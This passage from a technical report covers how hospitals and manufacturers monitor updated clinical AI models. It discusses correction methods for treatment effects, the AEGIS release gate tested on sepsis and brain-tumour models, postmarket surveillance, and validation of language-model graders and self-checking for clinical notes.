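The ethical case for an unscored group is weaker if developers can correct for treatment in some other way. The simplest is to record which patients doctors treated and use inverse propensity weighting. If 100 patients each have a 40% risk of becoming unstable without treatment and doctors treat 90 of them at random, the ten untreated patients can represent all 100 if each is counted ten times. If four of the ten become unstable, the estimated risk is 40%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If doctors treat all 100, this method can't estimate the untreated risk.

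The method therefore works worst when the model is accurate and doctors follow it closely. It also depends on recording every factor that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. A nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient "looks well" would bias the estimate.

According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, the correction is easiest when doctors give a new treatment only to patients whom the model flags. It is hardest when a new standard of care or another AI tool also changes who receives treatment.

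*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) tested several corrections in simulations of a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Doctors could arrange a follow-up appointment for high-risk patients. Follow-up lowers the observed positive predictive value by preventing some of the predicted readmissions. It also raises the negative predictive value, because the patients left without follow-up tend to be at lower risk.

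The researchers then made the model's predictions worse partway through and measured how quickly each method raised an alarm. Uncorrected monitoring was sometimes the fastest, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Randomising patients to follow-up or no follow-up sped up detection only when predictions worsened for patients with follow-up, and slowed detection when predictions worsened for those without.

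For this model, Feng and colleagues favoured a test of whether predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients. The test needs no randomisation or inverse weights, but it still assumes that the records contain the reasons for doctors' decisions. It can detect deterioration, but does not by itself provide unbiased data for training the next version.

A developer could also specify how doctors must respond to each score, for example by requiring them to stop a certain drug when the predicted risk is above 50%. The developer would then know exactly what the score had changed. But this would take decisions away from doctors, and Liley and colleagues note that it may also bring the score under medical device regulation.

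If a fixed rule decides who gets treatment, the developer can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise be very similar. This regression discontinuity design normally requires the model and threshold to stay the same. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends it to changing models by calculating the score each patient would have received from earlier versions. In a simulated heart-disease programme whose threshold changed every 100 patients, the estimated effect of referral was a 24.0 percentage point increase in attendance at a preventive visit (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), compared with a true increase of 24.7.

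This design leaves nobody unscored, but it measures the effect of treatment only near the threshold. If doctors treat everyone above a 30% risk, the results reveal little about patients at 80%, who may benefit much more or less than those near 30%. It also needs automatic treatment decisions, so it suits a referral programme better than an intensive-care unit, where doctors decide case by case.

### Silent running, staggered rollout and randomised versions

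In silent running, the new version calculates scores for current patients but shows them to nobody. This works well for a first release, because doctors are providing usual care without a score. During an update, however, doctors usually still see the old version's scores, which affect treatment. In the opening example, a silent version that predicted 20% would therefore look right, and one that predicted 40% would look wrong. Silent running can still reveal software faults, missing inputs or an implausible number of alarms, but it cannot show which version estimates risk more accurately unless the old version's effect is removed.

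A staggered rollout introduces a model at different sites at different times, ideally in random order. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that staggered the introduction of a model for emergency admissions across general practices. Patients at practices still waiting for the model are unscored, but every practice eventually receives it, which leaves no unscored patients for the next update. If the hospital staggers an update instead of a first release, the waiting sites still use the old version, so their outcomes include its effects.

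A randomised comparison assigns some patients to the old version and others to the new one, then compares how many become unstable. Because it measures the effect on patients instead of the accuracy of predictions, treatment prompted by the score is part of what it tests and does not bias the result. Every patient also receives a score, which is much easier to justify for an intensive-care alarm than leaving a group unscored, provided doctors do not yet know which version is better. But the comparison does not show what patients' risk would be without a score, so the developer still needs another source of training data.

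The main practical difficulty is the number of patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, studied a related design that assigns predictions at random to test whether they influence outcomes at all. They give a formula for the minimum number of patients in each group:

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the event rates in the two groups, and 3.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The formula gives about 40 patients per group for rates of 40% and 20%, but nearly 3,000 for rates of 20% and 18%, a more plausible difference between two versions of an alarm. A study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 6,000 patients per group, or 12,000 in total. Few manufacturers could recruit that many intensive-care patients for every quarterly update.

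The hospital needs far fewer patients if it runs both versions in the background and randomises only the patients for whom they disagree. When both versions sound the alarm, or neither does, care is the same whichever version is used. If the versions disagree on 12% of patients, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a difference of 2 points across all patients means a difference of about 17 points among that 12%. If the event rates in this group are 35% with one version and 18% with the other, randomising about 210 of these patients gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the hospital would find that many among roughly 1,800 patients. This assumes that doctors see only whether the alarm sounds. If they also see the predicted risk, a change from 55% to 90% could alter treatment even though both versions sound the alarm.

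## A sepsis model behind an automated update gate

After testing a new version, a manufacturer still has to decide whether to release it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes this decision by fixed rules, whereas a committee judging each version separately might change its standards from one quarter to the next. The researchers, from Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm and other institutions, tested the software on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

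The sepsis model cannot give early warning of sepsis. It uses measurements from a patient's whole stay in intensive care to predict whether sepsis occurred during that stay, so some of its inputs may date from after the sepsis began. Afdideh and colleagues chose a conventional model to test the gate and do not intend it for clinical use.

### A fixed test set and a changing one

The data came from 20,336 patients at Hospital A in a public collection. The researchers set aside 4,067 of them as a "golden" set, used to test every version of the model and never to train it. Each new batch of patients forms a "drifting" set, which AEGIS uses to test the version already in use. The batch also joins the training data.

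The golden set gives every version the same test but gradually goes out of date, while the drifting set is current but varies in difficulty. AEGIS therefore compares the released version's sensitivity on the two sets. This corresponds to what Burgon and colleagues call potential. A gap too large to be due to chance suggests a change in the patients, their data or their labels.

### The rules in order

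AEGIS also calculates a drift score from 34 of the model's inputs. The score is the share of these inputs whose distribution in the new batch differs significantly from their earlier distribution, based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction.

AEGIS checks each new version against the following conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies. Sensitivity and specificity are measured on the golden set.

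| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version's | Clinical review |
| 3 | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of the above | Approve |

A separate alarm covers the latest fully approved version. It sounds if any of these is true:

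- The version's sensitivity on the new batch is below 0.65.
- Its sensitivity on the new batch is lower than on the golden set by more than a tolerance, which the researchers put at 0.02 to 0.03.
- The drift score is above 0.90.

The floor of 0.65 comes from published reviews of sepsis models. Afdideh and colleagues call all the thresholds illustrative and say that a manufacturer must derive its own from a formal risk analysis. A manufacturer can also switch off some of the decisions. The researchers suggest that conditional approval may be inappropriate for a high-risk system.

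Conditional approval also leaves a gap in monitoring. If a hospital installed a conditionally approved version, the alarm would still be testing the earlier, fully approved one.

### Eleven iterations

The researchers trained the original model on 8,134 patients. Iterations 1 to 5 each added about 1,626 ordinary patients from the same hospital. The researchers designed the later batches to produce particular decisions.

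| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original patients | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Ordinary batches | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 clean records | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme inputs | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, plus alarm |
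| 9 | 3,000 clean records | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, plus alarm |

In total, AEGIS approved eight versions, approved one conditionally, sent one to clinical review and rejected one.

The AUC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 throughout, and even the rejected version scored 0.912. The large swings in sensitivity therefore came mainly from the researchers resetting the decision threshold at each retraining. At iteration 7, a clinical reviewer might only have needed to lower the threshold.

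The rules are much less strict about false alarms. The original version flagged 6.7% of patients without sepsis, and iteration 9 flagged 14.4%. In the golden set, iteration 9 raised roughly 285 more false alarms and detected 36 more sepsis cases. Doctors might accept that tradeoff, but AEGIS approved the version without their input because its rules require only sensitivity to stay close to the original version's.

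### When an alarm accompanies the decision

"Approve, plus alarm" at iteration 8 means that the new version passed while the version in use appeared to be at risk. The researchers had multiplied the inputs of 100 records by five and added a large offset. Those records barely affected a training set of about 21,000, but the alarm sounded because all 34 inputs had shifted.

Such an alarm does not strengthen the case for releasing the new version, although Afdideh and colleagues argue that it does. AEGIS tested the new version only on the golden set, whose inputs were normal. If a faulty monitor were sending values five times too high, the new version would probably fail as well. AEGIS would need to test the new version on the shifted patients too, as Burgon and colleagues' method requires, and keep some of those patients out of training. The sizes of the training sets show that each new version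 had already trained on the latest batch.

"Reject, plus alarm" at iteration 10 means the new version is unacceptable and the current one also appears to be failing. The researchers call this the critical state because refusing the update does not make patients safe.

In this case, though, the test data were wrong. The researchers had relabelled 80% of the sepsis cases as negative and 30% of the other patients as positive, and added heavy noise to the inputs. If 8.8% of patients really have sepsis, as in the original training data, only about 6% of those labelled positive are true cases, so a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of about 6%. A hospital that received this alarm should check the data before withdrawing the model.

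Rejecting the version also left the corrupted data in the training set. AEGIS's design calls for expert review before a batch joins the training data, but in the simulation every batch was added regardless of the decision. After iteration 10, 25,000 of the 48,994 training records were corrupted, and the next version would have been trained on them again. A manufacturer therefore needs to be able to remove bad batches as well as block bad versions.

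### An approval that broke the rules

Under its published rules, AEGIS should not have approved iteration 8. That iteration's sensitivity was 0.697, which is 0.026 below the first version's 0.723 and exceeds the allowed drop of 0.015. Iteration 7 went to clinical review for a smaller drop of 0.021, but the results table lists iteration 8 as passing the same check. Following the rules would have produced seven approvals and two clinical reviews.

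The paper also gives two different sets of conditions for approval. The general definition requires each model version to do at least as well as the one before and rules out approval when drift is high. The ordered list has neither requirement. Iteration 8 fails the general definition on both counts, and iteration 3 fails it because its sensitivity fell from 0.745 to 0.742. An auditor checking fidelity to the plan would first have to ask which set of conditions was the plan.

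The mistaken approval would also have weakened the alarm, whose reference is the golden-set sensitivity of the latest approved version. That reference fell from 0.753 to 0.697. With a tolerance of 0.03, the alarm would then have sounded only when sensitivity on new patients dropped to 0.667, instead of 0.723.

### What 357 sepsis cases can show

Afdideh and colleagues consider 4,067 patients enough to compare sensitivity directly with a threshold, and recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500. But sensitivity depends only on the patients who have sepsis. If the golden set has the same 8.8% rate as the original training data, it contains about 357 cases. At a sensitivity of 0.65, the standard error is

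√(0.65 × 0.35 / 357) ≈ 0.025

so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points on either side. The review band from 0.65 to 0.66 is one point wide, which is fewer than four patients. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.655 would land in it only about one time in six.

The band makes no practical difference for sensitivity, because the comparison with the first version already triggers a review for any value below 0.708. The next table shows what would happen to versions with known true sensitivity if AEGIS applied the rules as written.

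| True sensitivity | Reject | Clinical review | Pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | 3% | under 1% |
| 0.64 | 65% | 35% | under 1% |
| 0.68 | 11% | 76% | 13% |
| 0.723 | under 1% | 26% | 74% |
| 0.75 | under 1% | 3% | 97% |

These rules would rarely pass a very poor version, but about a quarter of versions with a true sensitivity of 0.723 would need a review.

For real products with smaller samples, the researchers recommend a non-inferiority test based on confidence intervals. With a margin of 0.015, this test would require far more data. If two equally good versions disagreed on 10% of sepsis cases, the new one would need about 1,700 sepsis cases for an even chance of passing. That would take roughly 19,400 patients, nearly everyone in the Hospital A data.

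AEGIS tests every iteration on the same golden set without the corrections for test reuse that Feng and colleagues developed. The set also contains only Hospital A patients, so after iteration 6 brought in patients from another hospital, the gate could not test whether new versions worked for them.

### Gaps in the drift score

A drift score between 0.70 and 0.90 triggers neither conditional approval nor the alarm. With 34 inputs, this gap covers shifts in 24 to 30 of them, while shifts in 11 to 23 lead to conditional approval and shifts in 31 or more trigger the alarm. A larger change in the patients can therefore get a weaker response than a smaller one. Extending conditional approval to every score of 0.30 or more would close the gap.

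The researchers lowered the start of the conditional range from 0.35 to 0.30 after analysing how the score varied in iterations 0 to 5. The published scores for those iterations are all zero, so they give little support for either figure. The change did not affect the run, because iteration 6 scored 0.412, which is above both. A change control plan could keep such thresholds fixed by allowing only one calibration, on separate data, before the gate goes into use.

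The drift score also depends on batch size, because it counts statistically significant shifts, however small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When a batch is compared with 8,134 earlier patients and the 5% significance level is divided among 34 inputs, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant in a batch of 100 patients, but only about 5 points in a batch of 1,626. A hospital that sent larger batches could therefore get a higher drift score even if its patients were changing no faster.

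Because the score covers only inputs, it cannot detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a drop in the released version's performance on new patients as an indirect sign of concept drift. They leave direct detection to future work.

That indirect check is unreliable in small batches. A batch of 1,626 patients contains about 143 sepsis cases, and the difference in sensitivity between the batch and the golden set has a standard error of about 4 points. With a tolerance of 2 to 3 points, the alarm would sound for roughly a quarter to a third of batches even if nothing had changed. The check also must wait for confirmed diagnoses, and if doctors act on the model's scores, treatment will affect the outcomes.

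### Estimating missed and false alarms with planted faults

The researchers planted faults in iterations 6, 8 and 10 to test whether AEGIS would respond, and it responded to all three. Iteration 7 added no new fault, but its version still went to review. The researchers attribute this to the patients from the other hospital who were added to the training data in iteration 6.

This shows that the software can produce every decision. It is weak evidence of how often the gate would catch a fault, because the researchers tried each fault once and chose its size to trigger the intended response. They also say that the sepsis run does not show how common such drift is in real hospitals. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%, and five ordinary batches without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%.

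A manufacturer could estimate both rates as follows:

1. List faults that could plausibly occur. A laboratory might change the units for lactate, for example, or one ward's late diagnoses might enter the records as "no sepsis".
2. Create each fault in several sizes, from trivial to severe, and train versions on many random samples of patients with and without it.
3. Measure each version's true performance on a large separate dataset and label the version harmful or harmless by a limit fixed in advance.
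4. Run all the versions through the gate without changing its thresholds.

The miss rate is the share of harmful versions that the gate approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops. If it approves 6 of 60 harmful versions and stops 18 of 90 harmless ones, the rates are 10% and 20%. The gate would have to catch 59 out of 59 faults of a given kind for the manufacturer to have 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. The third step matters because a planted fault can be harmless to the new version, as the 100 extreme records at iteration 8 probably were. The manufacturer would have to test the alarm separately, with faults in the data that reach the version in use.

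The faults should include some that affect only one group of patients. Afdideh and colleagues warn that an attacker could corrupt the training data in a way that harms a subgroup but leaves overall performance unchanged, and that the current rules might miss the attack. They propose running older approved versions in the background and investigating if the current version's outputs suddenly diverge from theirs, but they have not tested this.

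### Checking that rollback works

Neither AEGIS run included a rollback, which is needed when a version passes the gate and then fails on patients. Blocking a bad candidate does not require one because the old version stays in use.

A hospital and manufacturer can rehearse a rollback before each release. They restore the previous version, along with its decision threshold and the code that prepares its inputs, on a copy of the hospital's system. They then run it on a stored set of patient records and check that every score matches the one saved when the version was approved. They should also time the process and confirm that every ward receives the restored version. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a framework for software that coordinates clinical care. The framework similarly keeps its own rules in a registry with a change log and a means of rollback, and runs updates in the background before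 giving them more autonomy.

Even if the old software is restored correctly, it may have lost calibration since it was retired, so the hospital should also test it on recent patients. A rollback would not fix a fault like the one at iteration 8, because every earlier version would receive the same wrong inputs. The hospital would have to repair the data feed or switch the model off. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of the safety organisation ECRI urges buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

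### The same gate with brain scans

Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to a neural network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They measured the overlap between its outline and an expert's with the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The golden set was 200 patients scanned after treatment. The floor was a Dice score of 0.676, which was 0.05 below the score of a model trained on all the other post-treatment patients. A new version also had to match the latest approved one. They switched off conditional approval and clinical review.

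AEGIS rejected the first two versions, which had trained on few patients, and approved the next five. The best of these, at iteration 7, scored 0.742 on the golden set. The researchers then kept adding scans taken before treatment, and the score fell to between 0.698 and 0.723. AEGIS rejected all five remaining versions, which were above the floor and failed only the comparison with the latest approved version. This is better evidence for the gate than the sepsis run, because the shift came from real scans.

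However, the rule allowed no drop in score. The first of the five rejected versions scored only 0.019 lower than the approved one, which is less than the standard error of about 0.022 on each score. Unlike the sepsis alarm, this one sounded whenever the new version scored lower on its latest batch than its predecessor had on the previous batch, so a batch of harder scans could set it off.

### Gradual decline in the field

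Without monitoring like this, a regulator depends largely on reports of individual incidents. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports to FDA's adverse event database in a study of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

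Gradual decline does not appear in the database, because drift is not a reportable event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% risk for each of 100 patients when only 30 have the disease. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient at 80% risk may still be healthy, so the error shows only across the whole group. They propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in their training data and conditions of use. Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as a way to produce such reports.

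Recalls often come without a public warning sign. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. For 22 of the 43, they found no adverse event report in FDA's database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

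FDA has not settled what should replace or supplement these reports. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which was not guidance, FDA asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use to monitor AI devices in use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. AEGIS's thresholds are one possible answer to those questions. In August 2026, FDA (2026) raised postmarket monitoring again in a discussion paper on generative AI devices.

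Work on collecting the data has begun. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its safety reporting network to include errors involving AI, and on 3 December it announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. According to Health Data Management, ECRI is still looking for US hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework.

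## Clinical language models that help check themselves

AEGIS could score each version of its sepsis model by counting right and wrong answers. Discharge letters written by a language model are harder to score, because two safe letters can use different words, and changing one detail, such as whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, can make a letter dangerous. The model may also write a different letter each time it runs on the same record.

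Such a system can change without anyone retraining it. Manufacturers often build on a general-purpose model from a supplier, and the supplier may replace that model. An engineer may reword the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each case. The hospital may add a guideline to the documents the system searches. Some systems also keep a memory of earlier cases, so their behaviour can shift from day to day.

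### What to record before comparing versions

A before-and-after test is of little use unless we know exactly which version of the model ran before the update, and a product name doesn't identify the version. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" referred to several releases. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in the March 2023 release to 51% in the June 2023 release. Performance also varied in clinical work. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes using GPT-4 to decide which outcomes trial patients had experienced. GPT-4's agreement with the reference decisions differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.

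| Component | Example of a change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The supplier releases a new version | The exact release, with its date |
| Prompt | An engineer adds a rule about allergies | The full text |
| Output settings | An engineer allows more random variation | Every setting |
| Document store | The hospital adds a guideline | A copy of the documents and the search settings |
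| Memory | The system saves notes on a patient | The contents at the start of each test |
| Checker | The supplier updates the model that grades the letters | Its own model, prompt and pass mark |

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, a system whose list of open trials changes every week. The researchers fixed the list and all other components in advance for tests on past patients, but for current patients they used the latest list and recorded the other components. They recommend treating any substantive change to the model, prompts, search, trial list or matching policy as a new version that needs local testing. A change control plan would have to define "substantive", or every weekly change to the trial list could count as a new version.

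### A regression test for written output

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever the model, prompts, search method or document collection changes. The model's new output can differ from the old output, but it must not contain new factual errors or leak private data.

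For a system that writes discharge letters, a manufacturer could build the test as follows:

1. Doctors choose 200 patient records and list what each letter must include and must not claim.
2. Both versions write several letters for each record.
3. Doctors who do not know which version wrote a letter grade each error as major if it could change diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise as minor.
4. The manufacturer counts new and repaired errors separately, by severity.

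The repeated runs matter because chance alone produces apparent flips. Suppose a version has a 10% chance of making a major error in each letter. If it writes each of the 200 letters twice, about 18 records will have an error only the first time and another 18 only the second time. A tester who compared one run of each version could mistake such differences for 18 repairs and 18 new errors. As with random seeds in retraining, the tester can measure how many flips chance produces by comparing two runs of the old version.

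Detecting rare errors takes many runs. An error that occurs in 5% of letters for a particular record has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five runs.

The severity of the cases a model gets wrong can matter more than its total score. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on cervical disease. Its percentages correspond to 16 correct answers in 23 cases for ChatGPT-4o and 15 for ChatGPT-5, which is almost no difference. But ChatGPT-5 got one more precancerous case right and only three of the seven cancers, down from five. The sample is far too small to show that ChatGPT-5 is worse on cancer, but a result like this should prompt a larger test of cancer cases before release.

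### Eighteen versions of a note-writing system

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 versions of a system that turns primary care consultations into clinical notes. The versions differed in their prompts and in the steps the system followed. Each version wrote 25 notes, one per consultation. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, looking for hallucinations (statements the transcript doesn't support) and omissions of clinically relevant information. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Across all versions, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and 44% of those were major.

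The table compares three versions. The revised prompt added style rules and told the model to write "unknown" when information was missing. In the third version, the model broke the transcript into short facts, then wrote the note from them.

| Errors in 25 notes | Earlier prompt | Revised prompt | Facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
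| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Extracting the facts first made the notes much worse, and the researchers dropped it. The step sounds like a sensible precaution, and a manufacturer that considered prompt changes too minor to test could have released it.

The improvement from the revised prompt is less certain. If errors occur independently, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 and 1 more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions is harder to explain by chance. But each version produced only one note per consultation, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from variation between runs. The researchers also used each result to design the next version, so the later prompts may partly fit the test consultations. The totals also don't separate new errors from repaired ones.

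*Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* gives those separate counts for a Polish specialist examination in gastroenterology. Both models answered the same 101 of 120 questions correctly and the same 15 incorrectly. GPT-5 corrected three of GPT-4o's errors but made one new error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These counts were simple to make because each exam question has one right answer, whereas clinical notes need a grader.

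### Should a system's own judgement trigger action?

Doctors are slow and expensive graders, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to have a language model grade the text instead, even the same model that wrote it. A system might write a letter, check whether it is safe, and send it to a doctor only if the check flags it as possibly unsafe. A rise in the number of flagged letters might also trigger retraining.

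Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Self-evaluative reliability*, argue that manufacturers must validate this judgement separately before it triggers anything. Good clinical performance does not show that a system can recognise its own mistakes. They point out that neither FDA's guidance on change control plans nor IMDRF's principles for machine learning explicitly require such a test. Their article is an opinion piece, and its proposal has four parts:

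1. Compare the system's judgements with an independent reference standard on representative cases.
2. Set the pass mark in advance, according to what the judgement will trigger and the harm from a wrong one.
3. Repeat the test after any change that could affect the judgements.
4. Report the results separately from clinical performance.

How much validation is needed depends on what happens to the letters the system doesn't flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters contain a major error, and the system flags 100 letters, including 35 of those 50. If doctors still read every letter, the flags can only draw extra attention to the risky ones. If doctors read only the flagged letters, 15 letters with major errors reach patients without a doctor having read them. Using the number of flags to decide on retraining is also risky. If a new prompt made the system less likely to flag errors, the number of flags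 might fall from 100 to 50 even though the letters contained just as many errors as before.

### Repeatable but wrong

Dinc and Ardic distinguish reliability, whether the system gives the same judgement when it repeats the check, from validity, whether the judgement matches an independent standard. For example, a checker might read 100 letters, 20 of which contain a major error, and flag the same ten every time, although only two of those ten contain one. It would be perfectly reliable but would miss 18 of the 20 errors.

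*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that had to weigh a doctor's stated opinion against the clinical evidence. The models gave the same label to a case in 90% of their answers across repeated runs and different prompts, but their average accuracy was 24%.

A model and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a model and a clinician judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% they had entirely different concerns. Another language model compared the reasons, so these figures also depend on its judgment. If the checking model objects to a missing diet tip and the clinician to a missing drug interaction, acting on the model's reason would still leave out the dangerous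 interaction.

### Why one study found 0.2 and another 0.8

Evidence on model graders seems contradictory. Byun and colleagues had three language models write clinical reasoning for 1,000 hospital stays, and three models graded whether the conclusions were coherent with the evidence. Dinc and Ardic report that the graders agreed little with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.087 to 0.223. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, found that a model agreed well with doctors when grading summaries of patient records, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818.

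Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on categories, such as coherent and incoherent, beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of graders who give the same answer. If graders call half the cases coherent, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.2 means they agree 60% of the time. If they call 90% coherent, chance agreement is 82%, and the same kappa means they agree 86% of the time. High chance agreement can also lead to low kappa values for human experts. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed on 75% of one group of questions, but kappa was only 0.34 because most answers were "False".

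The ICC is for scores on a scale. Croxford and colleagues used a version that can be written as

ICC = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

MSB, the mean square between items, measures how much the scored items differ from one another. MSE, the mean square error, measures the disagreement that remains after removing each grader's overall leniency. If doctors give four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ICC is a perfect 1, even though none of the scores match. The model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, tended to match the doctors' scores or exceed them by a point. A high ICC therefore doesn't show that a fixed pass mark would work.

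The two results differ for several reasons besides the statistics:

- Byun and colleagues compared models with one another, while Croxford and colleagues compared one model with doctors.
- Croxford and colleagues used a detailed nine-item scoring guide. "Coherence" is harder to define. In *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation* (2024), even human reviewers had minimal agreement on it, because they had understood the criterion in two ways.
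- The ICC compares the median of seven doctors with the median of seven model runs, and medians smooth out individual disagreements. This form of the ICC also describes the reliability of an average. Converted to a single grader, 0.818 becomes about 0.69.
- The 0.818 was the best result among many models and prompts, on 40 test summaries. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.332 before further training. On a second summarising task, o3-mini scored 0.710.

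A model can therefore grade well if the task is narrow, the scoring guide is clear and someone has checked the model's scores against doctors' scores. Each evaluation by o3-mini cost about five cents and took 22 seconds, compared with ten minutes for a doctor. But adding more model graders doesn't guarantee better grading. In one case, o3-mini alone gave a summary's organisation 3 points, as the doctors had, but a discussion among several copies ended with an agreed score of 5.

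### From grading others to checking oneself

Byun et al. and Croxford et al. tested models as graders of separate output, so applying their results to self-checking is an inference, as Dinc and Ardic acknowledge. Self-checking may work worse than these studies suggest, because a model that gets a drug interaction wrong when writing may get it wrong again when checking. It may also work better, since recognising an error may be easier than avoiding one.

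More direct evidence gives little reason to assume that self-checking works. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" after a diagnosis. The models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports an experiment with a built-in critic that questioned the system's diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, so the critic brought no measurable benefit, though it may not have done harm.

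An update can also change how closely a model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are correct. In the Polish examination, GPT-5's stated confidence was higher for correct answers. The correlation was weak (0.28), but the researchers considered it an improvement over GPT-4o. A confidence threshold chosen for one version may therefore send the wrong cases to doctors after an update.

A manufacturer might instead look for signs that an update has made a correct answer wrong, and send those cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, it more often helped to compare the probabilities the two versions gave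 to the same text. No signal was best for every update, so a manufacturer would have to validate its chosen signal for each one.

### When the grader changes too

Replacing a grading model with a newer one can reduce its agreement with human graders. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive models to grade how well passages answered search queries. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. The experiment shows that a prompt validated with one grader may not suit its successor, although it tested search results rather than clinical notes.

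If the writing system and the grader change together, a better score may come from either change. Keeping the old letters and scoring them with both the old and new graders shows how much the change in grader affects the score. The figures in this invented example are the share of letters the grader marks as having a major error.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's letters | 20% | 10% |
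| New system's letters | 23% | 12% |

Both graders find more errors in the new system's letters than in the old system's. A manufacturer that scored each set of letters only with the grader in use at the time would instead see the error rate fall from 20% to 12%, because the new grader is more lenient. It finds errors in only 10% of the old letters, compared with the old grader's 20%. The manufacturer can still compare the two systems if the supplier has withdrawn the old grader, because the old score is on record and the new grader can score both sets of letters.

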